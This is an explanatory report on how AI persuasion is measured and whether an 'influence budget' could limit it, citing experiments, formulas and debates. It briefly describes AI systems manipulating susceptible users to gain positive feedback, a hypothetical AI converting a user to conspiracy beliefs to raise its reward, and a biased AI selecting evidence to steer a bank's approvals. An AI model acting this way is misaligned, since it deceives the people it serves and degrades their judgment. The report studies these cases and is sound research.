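# Measuring AI persuasion and drawing the line between persuasion and manipulation

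## How a change of mind is measured

Persuasion is communication that aims to change what someone believes, wants or does. Hundreds of millions of people now read text from AI systems every day, in chat assistants, companion apps and customer service windows. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that this text can shape people's opinions, purchases and actions. Much of that influence is harmless or useful, but some of it is not. A company can limit how much money an AI system spends, or how much computing time it uses, by tracking the amount and stopping the system when it reaches a cap. An influence budget would be a similar cap, fixed in advance, on how much a system may change people's beliefs, preferences or decisions over a period. To enforce it, the company would need a way to measure influence, starting with a unit to measure it in.

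People who worry about AI persuasion usually want to pick out the bad kind, because a cap on all influence would also catch good teaching and sound medical advice. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that a person can inspect and reject. This report's working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of engaging it. Bengio and colleagues draw the line slightly differently, defining manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. If a shopper knows that a salesman is flattering him but buys the coat anyway, the salesman has exploited his judgment. That fits the first definition of manipulation but not the second, because the shopper was aware of the flattery. Bengio and colleagues call the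 distinction between persuasion and manipulation contentious in practice.

Economists who study advertising and election campaigns mostly set aside the distinction between persuasion and manipulation. In *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) count as persuasion any message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. They exclude bribes and coercion, but deliberately include both the informative and the uninformative parts of a message. The measurements below follow that broad usage, so a five-point shift counts the same whether a sound argument or a trick produced it.

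### What can change

A change of mind can be a change in belief, attitude, intention or behaviour, and Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that a single conversation can change one of these without changing the others. Suppose a city is considering a charge on cars that enter the centre. A resident may believe that the charge would cut traffic, which is a view about what is true. Her attitude is how much she favours or opposes the charge, her intention may be to vote for it, and her behaviour is what she does on polling day. They cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which AI communicators persuaded about as well as humans overall, but changed people's intentions less than their attitudes.

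Beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour each need their own measure. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a study of conspiracy theories, measures belief on a slider from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). Attitude studies use a similar scale for agreement with a policy. Behaviour is harder to measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) counted a petition as signed only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates and pressed the button. Carrillo and colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity, which is closer to measuring an intention than behaviour.

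Researchers can also ask people how much a conversation changed their minds, as Carrillo and colleagues also did. This method depends on people remembering what they thought before and knowing what changed their minds. Most researchers prefer to take ratings before and after the conversation.

### The randomised experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three large studies of this kind with 76,977 participants in the UK. Each participant first rated a political issue on three items, each from 0 to 100, and wrote a few lines explaining their view. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to talk with an AI model instructed to argue for a fixed position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations ran for two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. Immediately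 afterwards, everyone answered the same three items again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the treatment group minus that in the control group.

Researchers can call that difference an effect because they assigned people to the two groups at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, including traits nobody measured. Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise by removing differences between people that existed before the chat.

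Comparing each person's second rating with the first requires a control group, because ratings vary from one moment to the next. Costello and colleagues, for example, recruit people who believe a conspiracy theory. A researcher who admits only people with high first ratings will include some who happened to answer high that day, and their second ratings will tend to fall even if nothing happens in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A control group drawn from the same believers shows the same fall, so subtracting its average change from the treated group's removes this fall from the estimate.

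Chance and dropout can also spoil the comparison. Two random groups never match exactly, so researchers report a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range built so that about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. Dropout matters because if people annoyed by the chatbot leave before the second rating, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants left after assignment, at somewhat different rates across conditions. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that those who left had not changed their views at all, and the main results held.

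The measured effect also depends on the choice of control group. If the control group has no chat at all, the groups differ in several ways, since the treatment group both heard an argument and spent ten minutes typing to a machine. An active control removes the second difference by giving the control group a conversation about something neutral. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how discussions with chatbots shift people's views, the control group chats about travel. This matters because half of the test's twelve topics concern relations between people and chatbots, and merely talking to a chatbot might change a participant's opinion on those. Costello and colleagues spread their control group over three topics (firefighters, the American medical system, and cats versus dogs) so that the result would not depend on the peculiarities of one. Even with an active control, the measured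 effect may partly reflect participants guessing which answer the researchers hope for, since only the treatment group hears the case for the policy.

Some studies compare AI with another persuader, which makes the measured effect smaller than a comparison with a neutral chat would. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, with a confidence interval from 6.8 to 9.7. The AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and so about 13 points more than the neutral chat, and a headline could report either figure as the effect of AI.

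### Four units

The simplest unit is a point on the 0 to 100 scale. Researchers often call these "percentage points", which can be confusing because the term also describes a change in the share of people who do something. An average shift of nine points in agreement does not mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides. Bengio and colleagues list a 16.5-point fall in belief in conspiracy theories in the same table as a 40-point rise in people's error rate, and warn that the studies measure effects in different ways.

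To compare results across scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers in the group. A five-point shift is 0.2 SD if the spread is 25 points and 0.5 SD if it is 10, so the result depends on who took part. Costello and colleagues admitted only believers, requiring a first rating of at least 50. This limits first ratings to half the scale and reduces their spread, so the same shift equals more SDs. In the second petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, support for the petition rose by 0.15 SD and signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. Because the units differ, these figures don't show which change was larger.

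A third measure is the share of initial opponents who end up in support. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 per cent of opponents switched to support after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. These are raw shares, and some opponents who start just below the midpoint of the scale will drift over it after a chat about anything. The difference between the AI and human shares is therefore better evidence of an effect than the 48 per cent alone.

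The persuasion rate comes from economics and applies to yes-or-no outcomes such as voting. It estimates the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and were not going to act anyway. In their journal version, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) explain that estimates from advertising, politics and finance are otherwise hard to compare. The formula is

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

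where

- yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action,
- eT and eC are the shares of those groups that actually receive the message,
- y0 is the share that would act if there were no message at all. Researchers usually cannot observe it and put yC in its place.

The first fraction corrects for people the message never reached, and the second for people who would have acted without it. In 1926 the political scientist Harold Gosnell reported sending a reminder card to one group of voters but not to another. Registration was 42 per cent with the card and 33 per cent without it. If everyone in the first group read the card, the persuasion rate is 9 divided by 67, or 13.4 per cent. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also give a made-up example in which letters raise turnout by one percentage point, a tenth of the group received a letter, and 80 per cent would have voted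 anyway. The persuasion rate is then 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50 per cent.

### One result in four units

In an example with invented numbers, researchers studying the city's charge on cars assign 1,000 people to a chatbot that argues for the charge and 1,000 to a chat about pets. Each group starts with 100 firm opponents at 20 on the agreement scale, 200 mild opponents at 45 and 700 supporters at 75, which gives an SD of 18.7. Half the people of each type in the treatment group open the chat, and the rest ignore it.

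In case A, every mild opponent who opens the chat moves from 45 to 55, and nobody else moves. In case B, the mild opponents stay at 45, and everyone else who opens the chat moves up ten points. The control group does not move in either case.

| Unit | Case A: 100 people move 10 points | Case B: 400 people move 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift on the 0–100 scale | 1 point | 4 points |
| Standard deviations | 0.05 | 0.21 |
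| Share of opponents converted | 33 per cent (100 of 300) | 0 |
| Persuasion rate | 67 per cent | 0 |

For the persuasion rate in case A, support is 80 per cent in the treatment group and 70 per cent in the control group, so f = 100 × 0.10/0.5 × 1/0.3, or about 67 per cent. The effect in case B is four times as large as in case A when measured in the first two units, but the other two show a large effect in case A and none in case B. A regulator who capped the average shift at two points would therefore block the chatbot in case B and allow the one in case A, while a cap on conversions would do the reverse.

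Expressing a change in points as standard deviations requires knowing the spread of responses. Expressing it as conversions requires knowing where people started and which of them moved, which published averages rarely show.

Another weakness of the persuasion rate is that the usual formula gives the true rate only under special conditions, such as everyone responding alike (Jun and Lee, 2018, *Identifying the effect of persuasion*). Jun and Lee define the true rate as the probability that a person who would not act without the message would act with it. In case A, the 67 per cent assumes that the 150 opponents who ignored the chat would have responded like the 150 who opened it. They may have ignored it because nothing would have changed their minds, in which case the true rate is 100 out of 300, or 33 per cent. If all of them would have changed their minds, it is 83 per cent. Jun and Lee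 also show that the formula can exceed 100 per cent when yC replaces y0, and the abstract of the published version says that the common measure often overstates the true rate.

### What an average hides

The one-point average in case A came from 100 people who each moved ten points, but 500 people moving two points each, or 20 moving fifty, would have produced the same average. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to protect individuals, because a two-point move is within the normal variation of a rating, while a fifty-point move is a change of mind. Opposite movements can also cancel, so there can be a good deal of change even when the average is zero.

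Subgroup averages are a little more informative than an overall average. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Part of that gap may exist because people who already agree have less room to rise, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can gain only five points.

Researchers disagree about how much people differ in their response to persuasion. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book draft on political persuasion, argues that everyone responds to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. If so, the average change describes nearly everyone fairly well. Carrillo and colleagues come close to the opposite view, having found that among their 770 participants, those who trusted AI more and were more agreeable and outgoing reported larger changes of opinion.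 But all 770 talked to an AI, so there was no control group. The study also relied on participants' own reports of how much their opinions had changed, and more trusting people may have reported more change without changing more.

Better data would not fully settle whether a conversation changed someone's mind, because each person has two possible outcomes, one with the conversation and one without, and nobody ever observes both. An experiment can estimate what share of a group changed sides because of a message but, as Jun and Lee note, it cannot identify which members did. Influence therefore can't be added up the way money can. Each payment can be recorded individually, but a persuasive effect can be measured only as a difference between two groups. A counter for influence would have to use estimates from earlier experiments, or some feature of the text as a proxy for the effect.

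## The view that influence can be budgeted

No one can observe how a person who used an AI would have developed without it, so an influence budget needs a baseline to stand in for that case. Supporters of budgets include the baseline, such as no AI at all or a human adviser, in their definition of influence. They count only the difference between how someone's preferences develop with the system and how they would develop under the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes five limits on how AI systems may change people, including a budget of this kind.

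Their argument starts from psychology. People hold passing wants, practical goals, a sense of who they are and broad values. These often conflict, change with age, hunger and circumstance, and form partly through use of the tools and menus available. The wording of a question can also change the answer. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. If wording alone can do that, a system that talks to someone every day will change what they want, whatever its designers intend. Kanwal and Tran therefore think that preventing influence altogether is implausible, and ask instead for limits on its size and speed.

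Some recent evidence supports the premise. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made their political opinions more conservative. Language models can also learn to influence users as a side effect of training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models that were rewarded only for positive feedback but learned to manipulate the small minority of users on whom manipulation worked.

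### A model in which preferences move

Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and one fixed reward function that scores the results. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the reward function change. They add a variable θ for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

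In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. The second exposure cancels the loss and the third brings the total to +100, so an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's scores will convert him whenever it has at least three steps. The original Bob would want the AI never to do this and the converted Bob would want it to continue, so no policy is best by both standards.

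Carroll and colleagues say that an AI system influences a person if the person's state of mind is likely to develop differently than it would under an "inaction policy", in which the AI does nothing. A designer could forbid any such difference, but when Carroll and colleagues added that rule, doing nothing became the only optimal policy in most of their examples. The rule would exclude teaching assistants and therapy chatbots, which are useful because they change people. A budget would allow some difference but limit how much.

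### Penalising a shift

An earlier study with the same lead author, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), tried penalizing a system for its influence on users. A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a person sees, can raise long-run engagement by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The study added two terms to the usual engagement score. The first is how much the chosen items would have appealed to the user's original tastes. The second is how much they would have appealed to the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, which serve as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The gaps between these scores and actual engagement, added up over time, measure how far the system has shifted the user's tastes.

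They tested this on simulated users, comparing two recommenders that both planned for long-run reward.

| Appeal of the chosen items, judged by | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, users engaged heavily with items that their earlier selves would not have liked. The penalty removed most of this mismatch but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. It also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users estimated from past choices, without direct access to the simulated users' tastes. But they had built the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they assumed they knew roughly how tastes determine clicks. They used simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's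 preferences to check the estimate. They also accept that the method penalises harmless changes in preferences, since no list of "safe" shifts will be complete.

### The budget itself

A penalty lets a system "buy" any amount of influence if the engagement is worth enough. Kanwal and Tran propose a hard limit instead:

Δ(t) = d(E[θt | π], E[θt | π0])

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δmax at every step t

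where

- θt is the person's preferences at step t,
- π is the AI system's policy and π0 is the baseline policy,
- E is the average over the ways things might go under each policy,
- d is a measure of distance,
- B is the budget for the whole period, from step 0 to step T,
- δmax is the largest gap permitted at any one step.

The sum counts gaps from the baseline, not the total change in a person's preferences, so a large change uses none of the budget if it would have happened anyway. A small gap that lasts can use more of the budget than a large one that closes quickly. For example, a gap of 0.1 over thirty steps uses 3 units, while a gap of 0.5 for a single step uses half a unit.

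Kanwal and Tran describe δmax as a limit on speed, but their formula doesn't quite provide one, because it compares the person with the baseline at the same moment rather than with herself one step earlier. A system could therefore move her the full δmax from the baseline in its first step, or move her from one side of the baseline to the other in a single step, a change of up to twice δmax, without breaking the rule. Limiting speed would require another term for the change between steps. Even then, a cap on each step may not keep the total change small if a person's trust in the system grows with use, a problem that *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses.

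The formula also averages the possible outcomes before it measures distance. If a chatbot is equally likely to push a user ten points left or ten points right, her average position is unchanged and the formula gives zero, even though she is certain to move. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition of influence, would detect the change.

Averaging over many users raises a similar problem, because a cap on the average doesn't protect the few people whose beliefs change most. Huleihel and Refael (2022), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, propose testing whether a platform's feed, compared with a reference feed, has moved users' beliefs by more than a set amount on average over a set period. They give two fair reasons for not basing the test on the most gullible user instead. Such a test would flag the platform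 as soon as one very suggestible person shifted slightly, which would leave nobody room to change their mind gradually. Bad actors could also set up fake accounts more gullible than any real user.

Another option is to let users set their own limits. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user who chooses how far her opinion may drift from where it began and clicks less to stay within that limit. With suitable settings, she stays within it and still gets some benefit from the recommendations. This approach only helps people who notice that they are drifting.

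### From 50/50 to 60/40 and back

Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of distance d open, but suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Wasserstein distance when preferences are expressed as probabilities. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to choose the train or the car. After a week of using an AI travel assistant, she is 60% likely to choose the car, and a week later she is back to 50%.

The Wasserstein distance is the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves. If the two options are one unit apart, going from 50/50 to 60/40 moves a tenth of the probability by one unit, so the distance is 0.10. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, here 55/45. It runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. For this change it is 0.0073 bits. Both measures give the same value for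 a change from 60/40 back to 50/50.

| Way of counting | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Along the path | 0.20 | 0.0146 |
| End to end | 0 | 0 |
| Gap from a 50/50 baseline, summed over the three readings | 0.10 | 0.0073 |

The end-to-end count misses the whole episode, although the commuter might have bought a car during it. Counting along the path overcounts, because it treats an assistant's reversal of its own influence as further influence. Kanwal and Tran's rule, in the last row, sensibly gives a higher total the longer the shift lasts. If the commuter stays at 60/40 for ten readings before returning, the total rises to 1.00 or 0.073 bits, while the other two rows stay the same.

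The two distances also treat small steps differently. Suppose the assistant moves her from 50/50 to 60/40 in ten steps of one point each. The Wasserstein distances still add up to 0.10, but the Jensen–Shannon divergences add up to only about 0.0007 bits, a tenth of the divergence for a single jump, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. A budget that summed these divergences would let a system move people a long way in small steps while using almost none of the budget. Taking the square root of each step's divergence before summing removes most of this reduction. Measuring every gap from the baseline also prevents it, since ten small steps then leave her as far from the baseline as one large step.

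### Limiting decisions instead of beliefs

Economists have a version of this view that doesn't require measuring states of mind. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, study a "receiver" who has to act on evidence from a "sender" with unknown motives. A quota fixes in advance how often the receiver will take each action, so the sender's reports can affect only which cases get which action. In one of their examples, an AI system assesses flagged transactions, and the rule is to approve 5 per cent of them.

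The sender's payoff in their model is

v(a, ω) = u(a, ω) + vB(a)

where a is the action, ω is the true state of affairs, u is the receiver's own payoff, and vB is the sender's bias towards certain actions regardless of the facts. Suppose training has given the AI a bias towards approval. If the bank approves whatever looks good in the AI's reports, the AI can raise its payoff by choosing analyses that lead to more approvals. With a quota of 5 in 100, the bank approves five transactions either way. The bias term is then a constant, and the only way for the AI to do better is to help the bank pick the right five.

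This protects the bank even if it doesn't know the size or direction of the AI's bias, or which analyses the AI could have run. Bergemann and colleagues prove that under these conditions, some quota minimises the receiver's worst-case regret among all possible rules. Regret is the shortfall from what the receiver could have achieved with full knowledge of the sender's motives and abilities.

They split regret into two parts. Agency loss arises when the sender supplies worse evidence than it could, and decision loss arises when the receiver doesn't act on the evidence in the best way. A receiver who always takes the action that looks best has no decision loss, but the agency loss can equal the full value of complete information, because a sender who likes the receiver's default choice can tell him nothing. A quota removes the agency loss but introduces some decision loss. If twelve of the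 hundred transactions are sound, the bank blocks seven sound ones, and if only two are sound, it approves three unsound ones. For yes-or-no decisions, the best quota makes the worst-case regret from approving too few equal to the worst-case regret from approving too many.

Punishing the sender for anything short of the best report can work as well as a quota, but only if the receiver knows what the best report would have been, which he usually doesn't with a new AI system.

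A quota is easier to apply than Kanwal and Tran's budget because a bank can count approvals and doesn't need to estimate what its staff would have thought without the AI. But the quota doesn't limit how much beliefs change, so a report can still take an official from complete doubt to near certainty about a transaction. The model also assumes that the receiver draws the correct conclusion from any evidence they receive. It therefore covers a sender who selects the evidence, but not one who exploits the receiver's poor judgment, which is the central case of manipulation.

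A quota protects the receiver less when the sender's bias depends on the facts of the case, as when an AI gains from approving one merchant's bad payments but not another's. Bergemann and colleagues show that a quota is still optimal, but it has to be set for the least informative report the sender could give. If that report contains nothing useful, the receiver should ignore the advice and take whichever action looked best beforehand. Quotas also suit decisions that come in large numbers, since a quota applied to one person's vote would amount to a lottery.

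### The cost of correcting a mistake

The main objection to a budget is that it measures how much people change but not whether they change for the better. Suppose a patient is 90 per cent inclined to refuse a good treatment because she wrongly believes it is dangerous. An AI system explains the evidence, and she becomes 90 per cent inclined to accept. Another patient is split 50/50 between the treatment and a useless supplement, and the system nudges him to 60/40 in favour of the supplement. Against a baseline in which neither patient changes, the Wasserstein gap is 0.80 for the correction and 0.10 for the nudge. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.53 bits for the correction and 0.0073 bits for the nudge. A budget large enough to allow the one correction would therefore also allow eight harmful nudges under the first measure and about 73 under the second.

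Kanwal and Tran's budget applies to preferences, and they have a separate rule for beliefs, but this doesn't remove the problem because correcting a belief often changes a preference. They cite their own finding that students' educational preferences shifted when the students learned that their theories about learning were wrong. The mathematics also gives no way to separate good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can retell Bob's story with the same numbers so that the influence seems welcome.

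One reply is to change the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. In the medical case it would be a competent doctor, who would also have corrected the first patient, so the correction uses no budget. The doctor wouldn't have recommended the supplement, so the nudge still uses 0.10. This resolves the example but changes what the budget measures. An AI that leaves the first patient's mistake alone is now 0.80 from the baseline, so it uses up budget by doing nothing. An AI also uses up budget if it explains the evidence better than the doctor would. The budget now limits departures from good advice, and somebody has to decide what good advice is.

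Letting users supply the baseline avoids that decision, but it can leave harmful influences in place. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, would require a platform's feed to stay close to what each user would see without filtering, such as posts in time order from the accounts they follow. They concede that someone who follows conspiracy theorists would keep seeing conspiracy theories, and they recommend other rules alongside theirs. Kanwal and Tran likewise accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence.

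Supporters can also exempt changes that people approve of. Kanwal and Tran already require that a person, judging by their preferences at the end of the period, not condemn what happened along the way. But this condition is additional to the budget, so a correction that the patient is grateful for still counts against it. Exempting such changes would allow her correction, but it would also allow Bob's conversion, since the converted Bob is delighted with it. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter test, in which every version of the person must rate the influence at least as highly as inaction. This protects the original Bob, but it could also block the medical correction, because the patient initially believes the treatment is dangerous and would object to being talked into it.

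A third reply is to set separate budgets by topic, or by how deep a preference goes. The experiment on X gives this some support. The University of St.Gallen's summary reports strong effects on opinions about current issues but none on which party people said they supported, and suggests that political identity may take much longer to shift. A regulator could allow a chemistry tutor a large budget for chemistry and almost none for politics. That would stop the tutor from using its chemistry budget to influence someone's vote, but it doesn't help with the two patients, whose choices fall under the same topic.

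Kanwal and Tran's rule on beliefs does take direction into account for matters of fact. It forbids influence that is expected to increase the factual errors underlying a person's preferences. The rule would forbid the nudge if the system had claimed that the supplement works. If the system had flattered the patient into trying the supplement without saying anything false, the rule might not apply, and the nudge would use 0.10 of the budget, as before.

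## The view that influence has no stable unit

A budget needs a unit that means the same thing across users and products, as a dollar or an hour of computing time does. Sceptics give three independent arguments that influence has no such unit.

### One person, one outcome

If a resident opposes the city's charge on cars, talks to a chatbot on Monday and supports the charge on Tuesday, the chatbot may have changed her mind, or a traffic jam on Tuesday morning may have. Nobody can observe what she would have thought on Tuesday without the chat. This is an example of what Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls the fundamental problem of causal inference.

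Holland describes a way around the problem that works well for machines. To find out whether a switch controls a light, someone can flick it on and off and watch. This assumes that the light would behave the same way at either moment and that the first trial doesn't affect the second. Neither assumption holds for people, because their opinions change with the news and nobody can undo a persuasive conversation before trying the alternative. The method is therefore less useful for measuring longer-lasting influence.

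Researchers therefore compare groups and estimate an average effect. Holland warns that if effects vary a lot, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to a particular person. If a counter on the resident's account showed that four of ten points of influence had been used, that figure would be an average for people like her. Software that predicts belief change from the text of a chat has the same limit if it is trained on group averages.

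When people change their minds in opposite directions, the changes can cancel out in an average. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out how many people's changes could be hidden this way. If 50 per cent of residents support the charge with or without the chat, the chat could have turned anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent of all residents against it.

Kallus narrows this range by using what researchers already know about people. Suppose half the residents drive to work and half cycle (the numbers are invented).

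| Group | Support without the chat | Support with the chat | Share turned against the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30% | 10% | 20–30% |
| Cyclists | 70% | 90% | 0–10% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 10–20% |

Among drivers, the chat must have turned at least 20 per cent against the charge, because support fell by that much, and at most 30 per cent, because only 30 per cent would have supported it without the chat. Among cyclists, it turned at most 10 per cent against the charge, because only 10 per cent oppose it after the chat. Overall support didn't change, so the chat must have turned as many people towards the charge as against it. Between 20 and 40 per cent of residents therefore changed sides because of the chat, although its average effect is zero.

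The persuasion rate doesn't solve the problem. The usual formula gives zero in this example, but the true rate is between 20 and 40 per cent of those who would otherwise have opposed the charge. Jun and Lee show that the formula gives the true rate if everyone receives the message and it never turns anyone against the view it promotes. The drivers break the second condition, so the formula gives only a lower bound, as *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) explains for a related method.

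Still, this table is also the best reply to the sceptics, because a regulator can cap a range. Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single number only in special cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded traits would have made the same choice without the chat. But the city could require the upper end of the range to stay below 5 per cent, which would give a company that wanted to pass a reason to collect better data.

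The average effect is enough for some purposes. Holland's example is a state education director who wants the best reading programme for all first graders and can judge it by the average score. A regulator deciding whether to allow a chatbot with ten million users is in much the same position. Researchers can also use Holland's method of estimating the effect separately in several subgroups to partly check Coppock's claim that people respond by similar amounts. Different estimates would show that people don't all respond alike, while similar estimates would make a common response plausible but not certain, because opposite movements could cancel out within each subgroup.

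This reply supports limiting a product's overall influence, but not measuring its influence on each user. Kanwal and Tran's formula tracks one person's preferences over time, but in practice it would have to use an estimate for people who resemble that person.

### The same words in a different setting

Even a group average often varies too much from one setting to another to serve as a unit. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, arguing against each participant's view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people had described an AI's position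 as fixed, which would make arguing with it seem pointless.

In two studies with 3,208 participants, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning about AI persuasion made people harder to persuade. A company could therefore change its chatbot's measured influence by adding or removing a warning above the chat window, without changing the model.

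The pace of the conversation matters too. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that the AI's lead over expert debaters disappeared when the debaters were coached and the AI was limited to human speed and message length.

Differences like these show up when researchers pool studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had to combine very different outcomes, including how often people complied with a persuader in a quiz and ratings of pro-vaccination messages on a five-point scale. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), which presents an AI system for meta-analysis, addressed the same question and found an I² of 88.3 per cent. I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies, with the rest due to chance. Because it is a proportion, it doesn't measure how far apart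 the results are, and very precise studies can have a high I² even if they differ little. But a value this high does mean that any single figure for the persuasive effect of language models is an average over quite different things.

The largest difference between settings may be whether people are paying attention. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting someone's attention in the first place is harder than being persuasive. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants sign up to give a chatbot their attention, whereas a political canvasser has to win it at the door. Participants also probably don't hold their views very strongly if they are willing to take part, and they treat the AI as a trusted source by default.

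Tadepalli looks for AI persuasion outside the laboratory and finds very little. In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that spending, yet they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, fewer than 2 per cent replied. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

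But the election results are weak evidence about conversations, because they concern ads made with AI. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without theirs, which is the fundamental problem of causal inference again. The low reply rate is more telling. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, long conversations full of information persuaded people most, but the researchers call it a "critical bottleneck" that people may not choose to have such conversations outside a survey.

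The unit also depends on whether people who don't pay attention are counted. Suppose one in fifty of the people a chatbot contacts finishes a conversation with it, and the chatbot moves those who finish by ten points. Its effect is ten points per person who finishes, or 0.2 points per person contacted. A two-point cap would ban the chatbot under the first measure and allow it under the second.

The gap between willing listeners and the general public predates chatbots. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in several kinds of American election, and ran nine more of their own.

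| Setting | Average effect on the vote, in percentage points | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The first row amounts to about one voter in 800, which Kalla and Broockman treat as zero. They think that by the end of a general election, voters have heard the arguments from all sides and most can simply follow their party. Ballot measures have no party label beside each option, so a leaflet or a visit can still change votes. Campaigns could persuade some voters even though the average effect is near zero. In a short summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that the canvassing group Working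 America used early experiments to find these voters. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition.

None of these campaigns used an AI that could answer each voter's objections at length, so the zero effect may not apply to chatbots. But the difference between the rows does apply, because similar kinds of contact had an effect in one setting and none in another.

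Laboratory figures can also be too low. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes two tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o. When contractors rated its written arguments, it ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When Zurich researchers secretly ran it on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, it reached the 98th percentile of users. Part of the gap may come from the measures, since one test used ratings of arguments and the other used counts of changed minds. But the Reddit accounts also invented identities, including that of a rape victim, which researchers in an ordinary experiment would not allow. Linch still places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, giving more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments.

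Supporters of budgets can answer that many useful measurements depend on the setting. A car's fuel consumption varies with the driver, the road and the weather, but regulators still compare cars by putting them all through the same test. They could do the same for chatbots by fixing the topics, the length of conversation and the mix of participants. Some of the variation is also predictable. Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern in their table to party labels and timing, and a regulator who knows what an effect depends on can test for the worst case.

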